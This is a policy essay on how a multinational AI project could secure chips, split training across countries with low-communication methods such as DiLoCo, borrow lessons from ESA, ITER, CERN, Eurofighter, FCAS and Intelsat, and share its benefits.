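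Sceptics can reply that the owners of these technologies depend on the United States too. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. SK Hynix supplies Nvidia, and the Bank of Korea estimates that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut infrastructure spending. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also need American military protection. Suppliers that refused to sell to the Americans would have few large customers left apart from China, and selling to China would worsen the quarrel with Washington.

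A dispute over ASML is testing how far an ally will resist American pressure. In April 2026, American senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the United States would impose the limits itself through the foreign direct product rule. The bill concerns machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than EUV. China accounted for a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company's finance chief says a complete ban on servicing would cut total revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

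The Dutch government has called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable", and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He also objects that the United States still lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. French president Emmanuel Macron has called for solidarity with any EU country under economic pressure, and the EU's trade commissioner has complained to Washington, as Global Times reported on 3 December.

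This is stronger resistance than in 2023, when the Netherlands restricted some of these machines under American pressure. But if the bill passes, Sjoerdsma's first step would be to ask the United States not to enforce it. He and the French trade minister have mentioned possible European countermeasures but have not threatened to withhold EUV machines. The resistance is also only weak evidence that the Dutch would ever cut off ASML's other customers, because they are now defending profitable sales and a cutoff would cost them money.

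Timing is another disadvantage for the middle powers, because a coalition's own AI project would probably suffer first in an exchange of export bans. The United States could stop deliveries of AI chips within days. If the experience of Chinese factories is a guide, an ASML boycott would take a year or more to reduce output, and it would damage factories in Taiwan and South Korea as well as those in the United States.

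The chokepoints are therefore more useful for modest requests than for large ones. Washington might well grant its suppliers guaranteed chips, or a minority vote in a project it controlled, to keep them cooperative. It is much less likely to give way if they use the same threat to build a rival project.

### What would test this leverage

Congress may add the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill in December 2026. If the act passes and the Netherlands complies within 150 days, that would be good evidence that controlling a vital technology gives an ally little power over Washington. If Europe retaliated and won an exemption, the case for using these chokepoints would be much stronger. The clearest test would be for a government to make licences for EUV machines or HBM conditional on access to American chips or models. If it refused licences and America then made concessions, that would confirm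 that the threat works.

A coalition that wanted its own project could find out more directly whether it could get the chips by asking for a contract for a million advanced ones, with delivery dates and an American promise not to block the shipments for several years. The European Future AI Initiative, which begins work in 2027, will be a smaller test of whether governments can recruit the staff. If it hires senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, pay and reluctance to work for governments may be less of an obstacle than they appear.

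## How the work could be divided among countries

Once a coalition had secured its chips, it would have to decide where to put them. Every member would probably want a share at home, for the jobs, the skills and some control. How much spreading the chips across countries would slow the project depends largely on how often the sites would have to exchange data, which varies greatly between parts of AI development.

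### Which parts of the work separate easily

Chip production already crosses several borders, which works because each company hands over a finished product, such as a lithography machine or a stack of memory. Several countries can also build data centres at once if they agree on the specifications. But each cluster of chips would have to be in a single country to be useful, because the chips need to be close together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of it and exchanges intermediate results with the others many times during every training step.

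Teams in different countries can also prepare training data separately. They might clean text in their own languages, license archives or write difficult problems for the model to practise on, and send the results as files. Someone still has to decide how much of each kind of data to use, because a poor mixture affects everything the model learns.

Most experiments fit on a single cluster, so a Finnish site could test a new learning method while a French one tried different data. The difficulty is coordinating the researchers, who constantly compare results to decide what to try next. That is easier if they work for the same laboratory and can read one another's notes.

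Reinforcement learning needs more contact between sites. Remote sites can run the model's attempts at problems and send back text and scores, which are small, but the sites need new weights regularly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), developers often let remote sites use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. In INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect's training run for a model with 32 billion weights, the machines making attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the weights. At that ratio, other countries could do 80 percent of the computing. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, which suggests that convenience still matters.

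Testing may even be better done by a foreign institute, which has less reason than the developer's own staff to overlook a problem. Deployment is the easiest part to divide, since each member can run its own copy of the finished model.

| Part of the work | What the sites exchange | How closely they depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Finished machines and parts | Little day to day, but one missing supplier can stop production |
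| Building data centres | Specifications | Little |
| Preparing data | Files | Little |
| Experiments | Results and ideas | Little technically, a lot among researchers |
| Pre-training | Changes to the weights, every few seconds or every half hour | A lot |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts and scores one way, new weights the other | Moderately |
| Testing | Access to the model, then results | Little, if testers keep to the release schedule |
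| Deployment | One copy of the weights | Hardly at all |

### Training one model at several sites

Pre-training is the hardest part to divide because every site is changing the same weights. In the ordinary method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then combine their corrections before anyone starts the next batch. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Each exchange moves

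10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

This takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the chips need five seconds to process a batch, they will be idle 97 percent of the time. Now suppose the sites exchange their changes only once every 500 steps:

160 ÷ 500 = 0.32 seconds per step

The chips are then idle only about 6 percent of the time.

Governments could buy a faster link instead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme case in which 23 American sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power train a model of 72 trillion parameters. The sites exchange corrections after every batch, over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each connection would have to carry six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Yet the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent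 of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. For the one-trillion-parameter model, a cable like MAREA could move the data in less than a tenth of a second if the project had the cable to itself.

So a coalition could link its sites if it paid for good connections. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, because a network has more places where something can fail, needs permits from more authorities, and would be a handicap if a new training method required more communication. It expects companies to link distant sites mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google has introduced a network that lets it treat a campus of data centres as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for longer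 links.

### Low-communication training

Google researchers introduced the method that makes exchanges every 500 steps practical in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone for up to several hundred steps on its own share of the data. It then calculates how far its weights have moved. The system averages these changes across all *M* sites:

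average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site *M*) ÷ *M*

It updates the shared model using the average and some momentum from earlier rounds, which works better than averaging alone. Every site then receives the new weights and starts the next round.

This method is less efficient than ordinary training because each site's copy of the model learns from different data between exchanges. The copies diverge, and some of their changes cancel out when they are combined. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this loss to less frequent communication. Epoch AI cites an estimate that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. The loss grows with the number of sites, but a coalition of governments might have ten, far fewer than the thousands of home computers that some enthusiasts hope to connect.

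Later versions reduce the traffic further or tolerate more disruption. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, which avoids sudden bursts of data. SparseLoCo compresses and sends only the largest changes, and keeps the rest for later rounds. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinating computer merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for slow or broken sites, which can catch up later. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

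Decoupled DiLoCo would suit governments, whose machines differ in age and might drop out because of a power cut or a political quarrel. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested it on two generations of Google chips running at different speeds. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with every group of chips waiting for the slowest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

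They found no overall loss of quality in models of up to nine billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In Google's comparison, the new method scored 64.1 percent on benchmarks and the conventional one scored 64.4 percent. The results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors, and a frontier model could easily be a hundred times larger.

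The largest finished pre-training run over ordinary internet connections seems to be Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, this took

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a thousandth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips worked about 94.5 percent of the time. For comparison, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 has 550,000 chips working together, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

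It is hard to say how much quality the Covenant run lost, because nobody trained the same model at a single site. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023, and developers have since found much better training methods. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

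Two other projects claim larger models. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model whose developers stopped training after about two days, when it had been trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant. They divided the model itself into 16 consecutive parts and put each on a separate chip, with the chips spread across five American data centres. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one location. The company 0G advertises its DiLoCoX system at 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a general training framework, not a finished model.

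Europe's public computers can at least handle large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model of about one trillion parameters on shared public machines in the EU. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters to process each fragment of text, so it needs less computing than its size suggests.

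Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem. Volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough this decade. Governments could do so more easily, because each could contribute a large data centre.

### Fair return

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want some of the work as well as the result. The European Space Agency (ESA) formalises this as fair return, a rule that each member's companies should receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. ESA measures it with a return coefficient:

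return coefficient = member's share of contracts ÷ member's share of payments

A coefficient of 1 means the two shares match. Suppose one country pays $5 billion of the $50 billion that members contribute to an AI project, or 10 percent. Its companies win $3 billion of the project's $40 billion in contracts, or 7.5 percent, so its coefficient is 7.5 ÷ 10 = 0.75. To raise it to 1, the project would have to give the country's companies another $1 billion of that work, even if firms elsewhere could do it better or for less.

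The rule would fit an AI project badly because so much of the money goes on chips. Suppose the United States paid 52 percent of the cost of a joint project, matching its shares in MacAskill's plan, and American companies won 80 percent of the contracts. The coefficients would be

United States: 80 ÷ 52 = 1.54

all other members: 20 ÷ 48 = 0.42

A strict rule would move 28 percent of the contracts away from American companies, though no other member has a company that could replace Nvidia.

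Members can also contribute in kind, by supplying equipment, computing time or staff instead of cash. This guarantees that the work stays in their own countries, but the project's managers lose much of their control over price and quality.

### Five joint projects in Europe

Fair return, in-kind contributions and cash budgets all have long records:

| Project | How members contribute | Who does the work | Cost | Delay |
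|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 6, an ESA rocket | Cash | Companies in countries that paid, roughly in proportion | About €4 billion | 4 years |
| ITER, a fusion reactor | Mostly parts | Each member makes its own parts, for assembly in France | From about €5 billion to over €20 billion | About 18 years |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | Mostly cash | One main site, with competitive contracts | Nearly a fifth over budget | 3 years |
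| Eurofighter | Cash, according to aircraft ordered | Fixed national shares and four assembly lines | Up 75% per aircraft for Britain | 4½ years |
| FCAS, a planned fighter system | Cash | In dispute | About €100 billion expected | No demonstrator yet |

Fair return helps ESA raise money, because ministers can tell voters that most of the money will come back to domestic companies. In November 2025, members pledged a record €22.1 billion for three years. But members' companies expect work even when they aren't the best choice. Workers assemble Ariane 6's main stage near Paris and its upper stage in Bremen, and the rocket has needed subsidies of up to €340 million a year to compete. ESA has since begun trying a "fair contribution" rule for new launchers, under which it chooses the best bids first, then asks the winners' governments to pay a corresponding share.

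ITER relies most heavily on in-kind contributions. The European Union covers about 45 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9 percent each, mostly by making parts. All the members wanted to learn how to make the difficult parts, so they divided even single components. South Korea makes four of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel, and Europe makes five. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator held up assembly, partly because the edges of the first sections did not match well enough to be welded, and the repairs took years. Some of the delay comes from the machine being new, but a single manager could at least have ordered all nine sections from one factory.

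CERN's members mostly pay cash in proportion to their national income, and together provide well over a billion Swiss francs a year. The laboratory can therefore hire its own staff and generally buy from the cheapest qualified supplier. If a company from a country that wins few contracts bids close to the lowest offer, CERN lets it match that offer. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that over 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build the Large Hadron Collider. CERN managed the accelerator, while outside institutes contributed much of the equipment for the detectors, which are separate machines placed around the ring. The collider was also late and over budget, but by far less than ITER.

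Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain divided the work on the Eurofighter according to how many aircraft each would buy. After Germany cut its planned order from 250 to 180, the countries had to renegotiate, and Britain got about 37 percent of the work, Germany 29, Italy 20 and Spain 14. Italy makes the left wings and Spain makes the right. Each country also has its own assembly line, though one or two lines could have built all the aircraft. British auditors found in 2011 that the cost per aircraft had risen by 75 percent, partly because Britain had cut its order, which spread the fixed costs over fewer aircraft.

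France and Germany announced the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The planned system includes drones, a data network and a fighter due to enter service around 2040. France's Dassault is meant to lead work on the fighter, but the three countries agreed to equal shares, which gave Airbus two-thirds of the work through its German and Spanish branches. Dassault says it cannot lead unless it can choose its suppliers. In 2025, it was reportedly seeking about 80 percent of the fighter work, which Germany would not accept.

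The governments missed their own end-of-2025 deadline for settling the matter. In February 2026, German chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether his country needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Airbus said it would support building two separate fighters if the governments asked for them. By then, more than eight years after the announcement, the partners still had not agreed to build a flying demonstrator.

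Five projects are too few to prove that one arrangement is best, especially as their technologies differ so much. But the worst problems seem to arise when members divide the work of building a machine whose parts depend closely on one another, or when nobody has the authority to choose suppliers. An AI project would need to avoid both, because a four-year delay that did no lasting harm to a rocket programme could leave an AI laboratory too far behind to catch up.

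### How Intelsat divided the work

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for an international AGI project, was set up much faster. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system, partly to win prestige in the Cold War. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries. In August 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat would own the satellites, and COMSAT would manage them.

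Each member's share of the organisation depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60 percent, partly because long-distance calls within the country, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, also counted. Members provided capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment.

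Intelsat's rule resembled fair return, but according to Forethought, members' companies would receive contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive. In the 1960s, few companies outside the United States could meet that condition. Hughes built the first two generations of satellites and TRW the third. Both companies were American, so the great majority of the early contract money went to the United States. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology.

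The first satellite went up in April 1965, only eight months after the agreement, because COMSAT had already ordered it. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The other members did little of the manufacturing, but they had free access to the inventions and technical data the programme produced. The members bought one central system from the best supplier, and each country could own and control the earth stations on its territory that connected the satellites to its telephone network.

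They gained more later because the United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40 percent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and set out a procedure for members to create separate systems.

European industry also caught up, partly because of a dispute with the United States over Symphonie, a communications satellite built by France and Germany. The United States would launch it only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat, which helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Ariane launched an Intelsat satellite in 1983. Intelsat's members later faced growing competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and they privatised the organisation in 2001.

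### Where the comparison with AGI fails

A satellite call between two countries needs an earth station at each end, so the United States needed other governments' consent to build a global satellite network. It could use AGI at home without anyone else's consent. In the 1960s, the US government also had strong influence over the satellite industry because it had developed much of the technology and controlled the rockets. Today, private companies own the leading AI models and nearly all the advanced AI chips.

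Promises about the future could also be worth less for AGI than they were in 1964. Everyone then expected the American lead to shrink, so European governments could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. If AGI speeds up AI research, the lead might grow instead, and the United States would have little reason to make concessions at the next negotiation. Forethought recognises this possibility.

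Military and civilian uses would also be harder to separate for AGI than for satellites. Armed forces set up their own classified satellites and left Intelsat mostly to civilians. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. The same AGI model could serve both civilians and soldiers, so the United States would probably be much more reluctant to share technical details about it.

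In one respect, America's allies are in a stronger position than they were in 1964, because the United States needs their chips and chipmaking machines, whereas it did not need their satellite technology. Forethought points out that this might slow negotiations, since countries with something to offer may hold out for a better deal.

### One management, several sites

An AI project could separate the central system from national equipment, as Intelsat did. One laboratory would choose the model's design, the data mixture and the training schedule, and would award contracts to the best bidder. Members would prepare data, test the finished models and run them in their own data centres. They could also host experiments and generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, as long as the laboratory decided what to run.

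The final pre-training run is the main reason to concentrate chips, though the cost of dividing it may be modest. If dividing a run among eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, the project must use half as much again to get the same result. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of the research computing budget. The extra cost would therefore be

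0.5 × 9.6 percent = 4.8 percent

to

0.5 × 22.6 percent = 11.3 percent

of that budget. This leaves out network costs and assumes that results from small models hold at the frontier, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the project can keep its experiments within single sites. If the estimate is roughly right, members could share the training run for much less than the four countries paid to share the Eurofighter.

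Even with low-communication training, countries would still have to agree on who was in charge. The FCAS partners are arguing mainly about who leads and who chooses the suppliers. An AI project could work reasonably well across eight sites if it had one director, but probably not if eight governments were arguing over the data mixture, even at a single site. Cash contributions would help the director, as they have at CERN.

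Countries could still usefully contribute in kind if they supplied things the rest of the project did not have to wait for, such as a complete data centre, a supply of electricity or a block of computing time. If one contribution arrived late, work could continue with the others, especially with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo. A project should avoid asking one country for the chips, another for the network and a third for the cooling of the same cluster, because any late delivery would leave the whole cluster idle, much as a faulty section can delay ITER.

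The European Future AI Initiative may receive 100 million GPU-hours a year from its seven governments, but Libnanews reports that they have not said how they will divide the hours. If the countries contributed equally, each would supply only about 1,600 chips running all year. Blocks of that size would suit separate experiments better than one large training run.

DiLoCo also needs a full copy of the model at every site, so each host country would have the weights on its territory. Orion's method would give each host only part of the model. Members that did not entirely trust one another might accept the slower training that this method involves.

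### What a country without a site would want

A member country might agree to go without a data centre more readily than its politicians first suggested. Most of the money for an AI data centre goes on chips, which would come from the same few suppliers wherever the project built it. Local companies would get the construction work and sell the electricity, but a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. The main benefit of hosting is control, because the host government could inspect the data centre, protect it or, in a crisis, seize it.

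The negotiations over ITER suggest what compensation might look like. Japan wanted to host the reactor but agreed in 2005 to let France have it. In return, Japan received a fifth of the staff posts, a share of Europe's industrial contracts and European money for fusion research facilities in Japan. A Japanese official also became ITER's first director-general. Japan was well placed to ask for this because it had a serious rival bid and could have held up the project.

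Members of an AI project could trade similar things. A country without a training site might ask for guaranteed computing time, jobs for its researchers at the central laboratory, and the right to host the next cluster. The most valuable concession would probably be permission to keep a working copy of each model in its own data centres, much as Intelsat's members owned their earth stations. The country could then keep using the model during a dispute with the host. A promise of access over the internet would be worth much less, as America's allies learned when Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026.

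Smaller members would have less bargaining power than Japan did, because most could offer only a few percent of the budget and the project could go ahead without them. They would do better to negotiate as a group, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

### Evidence that would help

The most useful technical test would be to train the same large model twice, once at a single site and once across several countries. Each run should use at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B, and the sites should be full-sized data centres with different owners. If the two models performed equally well, there would be little technical reason to keep a joint project's training at one site. If the divided run needed twice as much computing, members would have to decide how much they would pay for sites of their own. It would also be informative if a leading American developer trained a flagship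 model across distant regions, since the developer would be risking its own money.

The political side will be harder to test, but EFAI should provide some evidence in 2027, when its laboratory begins work and the seven governments have to agree on where the computing time will come from. It would be a good sign for a larger project if the laboratory's director could choose the best machines and researchers regardless of nationality. Each government might instead reserve its GPU-hours for its own researchers, in which case EFAI would in effect be seven separate national programmes.

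## How the benefits could be shared

Most countries would host no data centre and hold no contract in a joint project, so they would gain only what its members agreed to share. Few could build an equivalent project themselves. About 75 percent of the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

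### What a project could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things to share: the resources that go into making AI, access to finished systems, and money. Separating computing time from technology is useful because a project can stop lending its computers but cannot take back a training method it has shared. Governments can also promise not to use AI against one another.

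| What members share | Example | Whether they can take it back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A percentage of profits | They can stop future payments | The recipient still depends on foreign AI |
| Access to models | Cheap use over the internet | At once | Of little use without electricity and internet |
| Computing time | Hours on a shared cluster | At once | Of little use without data and trained staff |
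| Technology | Weights or training methods | No | Misuse, and new competitors |
| Non-aggression | A pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | By breaking the pledge | Hard to enforce |

Income is the most flexible benefit to share, since a country can spend it on clinics or roads if it needs those more than AI. Access to the AI may cost the project less, but it doesn't reach everyone. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection.

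Computing time and technology would help countries develop their own AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled" transfers of computing power, algorithms and data to developing economies, and cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent. Computing power, algorithms and data are each much less useful without the other two, and without people who can use them. According to a count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

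Under Forethought's draft treaty for an American-led project, members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people in its territory. They would also give other countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define. If a government feared AGI mainly as a weapon and believed the non-aggression promise, it might value that promise more than any dividend.

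### Why members might share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, make the moral case. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they give five arguments:

- People have human rights to essential goods that technology can provide.
- Developers could do a great deal of good at little cost to themselves.
- It is unfair that people's prospects depend so much on where they are born.
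- Every invention draws on knowledge that people all over the world have built up.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and those who profit from them should help to put this right.

None of these arguments is enough alone. The argument from human rights, for example, supports sharing only until people have what they need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. They contrast the family that kept its obstetric forceps secret for more than a century with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying. Their argument counts against a project that shares nothing, but negotiators can't use it to decide whether to give away 10 percent or 30.

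Members might also share the benefits to make the project more legitimate. A UN scientific panel found that 118 countries take no active part in the main discussions of AI governance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Nine founders building AGI would make decisions for billions of people who had no vote. A dividend might make this more acceptable, though some governments would probably prefer a say in those decisions.

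Finally, members might offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for not racing. Belfield points out that many international agreements look more like deals than charity. A government that expects a decent share even if it loses the race has less reason to take risks to win. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates nearly all remote work and China threatens war. The United States agrees to slow down under Chinese monitoring, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth.

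If the aim is fairness, the benefits would go mainly to the poorest people, but if the aim is to prevent a race, they would go to the few countries that could take part in one.

Governments may need to do very little to share the benefits, because markets already take AI to most countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this spread from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues cite hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's freely available Llama 2 in more than 150 countries. If good models continued to spread this way, poorer countries might need money and electricity more than special access. This argument would be weaker if a project kept its best models secret for security reasons.

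### Forethought's split in dollars

The 10 percent of shares that Forethought's plan reserves for countries in good standing (those that keep to its rules) would be free, unlike the shares in Bostrom's open global investment. The owners of the other 90 percent therefore have to cover the whole cost. If the project cost $1 trillion, and they paid in proportion to their shares, the bill would be:

| | Share of the project | Share of the cost | Payment |
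|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 57.8% | $578 billion |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 16.7% | $167 billion |
| Later buyers | 23% | 25.6% | $256 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0% | $0 |

(The payments add up to slightly more than $1 trillion because of rounding.) The free shares add $58 billion to the American bill, which would otherwise be $520 billion. The later buyers are a greater worry, because the project would need much of the money before they had all bought in. If none did, the United States would have to pay 52/67 of the cost, or $776 billion.

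Half of the free 10 percent would go to countries in equal parts, and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 3 percent of the world's people would receive

5% ÷ 190 + 5% × 0.03 ≈ 0.18 percent

of the profits. For each $1 trillion of profit, that is about $1.8 billion, or roughly $7 for each of its 246 million people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe extreme poverty as living on less than about $3 a day, so $7 would support someone at that level for just over two days. To pay each person a dollar a day, the project would have to make about $51 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of everything the world now produces. That would be absurd for an ordinary company, but perhaps not for one that owned AI able to do nearly all work.

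The equal parts greatly favour tiny states. For each $1 trillion of profit, a country of 10,000 people would get about $26,000 per person, while India would get about $6 per person. Dividing the whole 10 percent by population would give everyone on Earth about $12, which seems easier to defend. Small states might object but would have little power to insist on equal parts.

The formula is also a poor way to prevent a race. China would receive about 0.9 percent of the profits, or $9 billion of every $1 trillion, for letting an American-controlled organisation limit the largest Chinese training runs. To agree, it would need a separate and much larger offer. Most of the other recipients could not train a frontier model anyway, so paying them not to would do little to prevent a race.

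### How much the leader would give up

A simple model shows how much of the prize a leading country might concede to its partners. It is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real values. Let *V* be the value of success and *C* the cost of the project. The leader has a chance *p*₁ of succeeding alone and *p*₂ of succeeding with partners, who pay a share *k* of the cost and receive a share *s* of the prize. The leader's expected gain is

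alone: *p*₁*V* − *C*

with partners: *p*₂(1 − *s*)*V* − (1 − *k*)*C*

The most it would concede is the share that makes these equal:

*s* = 1 − (*p*₁*V* − *kC*) ÷ (*p*₂*V*)

Suppose the project costs $1 trillion, partners pay 30 percent of it, and the chance of success is 50 percent with or without them. The leader would give up at most $600 billion of the prize in return for the partners' $300 billion, because it gives up anything only if the project succeeds. That is 6 percent of a $10 trillion prize but only 0.6 percent of a $100 trillion one. A larger prize therefore reduces the share that partners can obtain by helping to pay for the project.

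The partners can get far more if they change the chance of success:

| | $10 trillion prize | $100 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|
| Partners only share the cost | 6% | 0.6% |
| Their help raises the chance from 50% to 60% | 22% | 17% |
| Their opposition would cut the leader's chance alone to 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Their bureaucracy cuts the joint chance to 45% | −4% | −10% |

The negative figures mean the leader would want extra payment to accept partners. In the third row, the partners have real leverage, perhaps because they could withhold chipmaking machines. This leverage keeps most of its value however large the prize becomes.

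Under Forethought's split, the United States would give up much more than in any of these cases. The other shareholders would pay 42 percent of the cost and receive 48 percent of the profits. If the United States thought it had a 50 percent chance of succeeding alone, it would accept these terms for a $10 trillion prize only if partners raised the chance to about 88 percent. The chance would have to reach 95 percent for a $100 trillion prize, but only 56 percent for a $2 trillion prize.

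The model assumes that the leader cares only about its own expected income. American leaders might accept less money for a safer project or a more peaceful world, and under Forethought's plan they would still control most decisions. They might also refuse to give up control of a decisive weapon for any amount of money. But unless American leaders are generous or frightened, their partners will need something more persuasive than help with funding the project.

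### A prize of unknown value

Negotiators would have to divide the benefits before anyone knew what AGI was worth. A fixed payment could prove ruinous or trivial, so a percentage is safer. Dennis and colleagues describe one version, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies may agree to this more readily while such profits seem remote.

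Companies that promise to share their profits may change their minds as the profits get closer. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A voluntary promise is therefore much less reliable than a binding percentage. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets no percentage and commits members only to work "in good-faith" on distributing the benefits.

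Governments have tried before to share benefits whose size they did not know. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals of the deep seabed, which lie outside any country's jurisdiction, the "common heritage of mankind". An international authority would license miners, share out some of the proceeds and run its own mining company. Private miners would have to sell that company their technology. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries also stayed out.

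In 1994 governments revised the rules to drop the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production, and to give industrial countries more power to block the authority's decisions. Most of those countries then joined. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate never approved it. By mid-2025 nobody had mined the area commercially, so there were no mining profits to share. President Trump had by then ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining there.

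Early hopes of quick riches from the seabed were wrong, which supports sharing benefits by percentage. The bigger problem was that a majority of countries had written terms that the owners of the technology would not accept, and those owners could wait. Forethought avoids this by offering the United States a majority from the start. The seabed rules also suggest that compulsory technology transfer is among the hardest concessions to get from a technology leader, and that the strongest country may stay out even after winning most of its demands.

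### Technology that people could misuse

The proposal in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three parts: redistribution, technology transfer, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The usual way to limit that spread is to offer older models, narrow systems for work such as medicine and farming, or supervised access over the internet.

Supervised access can disappear overnight, though, as it did with Claude Fable 5. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity. These would help in an ordinary commercial dispute, but a contract might not override a national security order.

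*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using special chips to run a shared model privately in the recipient's country, but only for agreed uses. The provider could not take the model back. This would give the recipient much of the security of owning the weights without most of the danger. However, it is difficult to make chips that a determined government cannot break open or modify. Dennis and colleagues think such controls need a lot more research.

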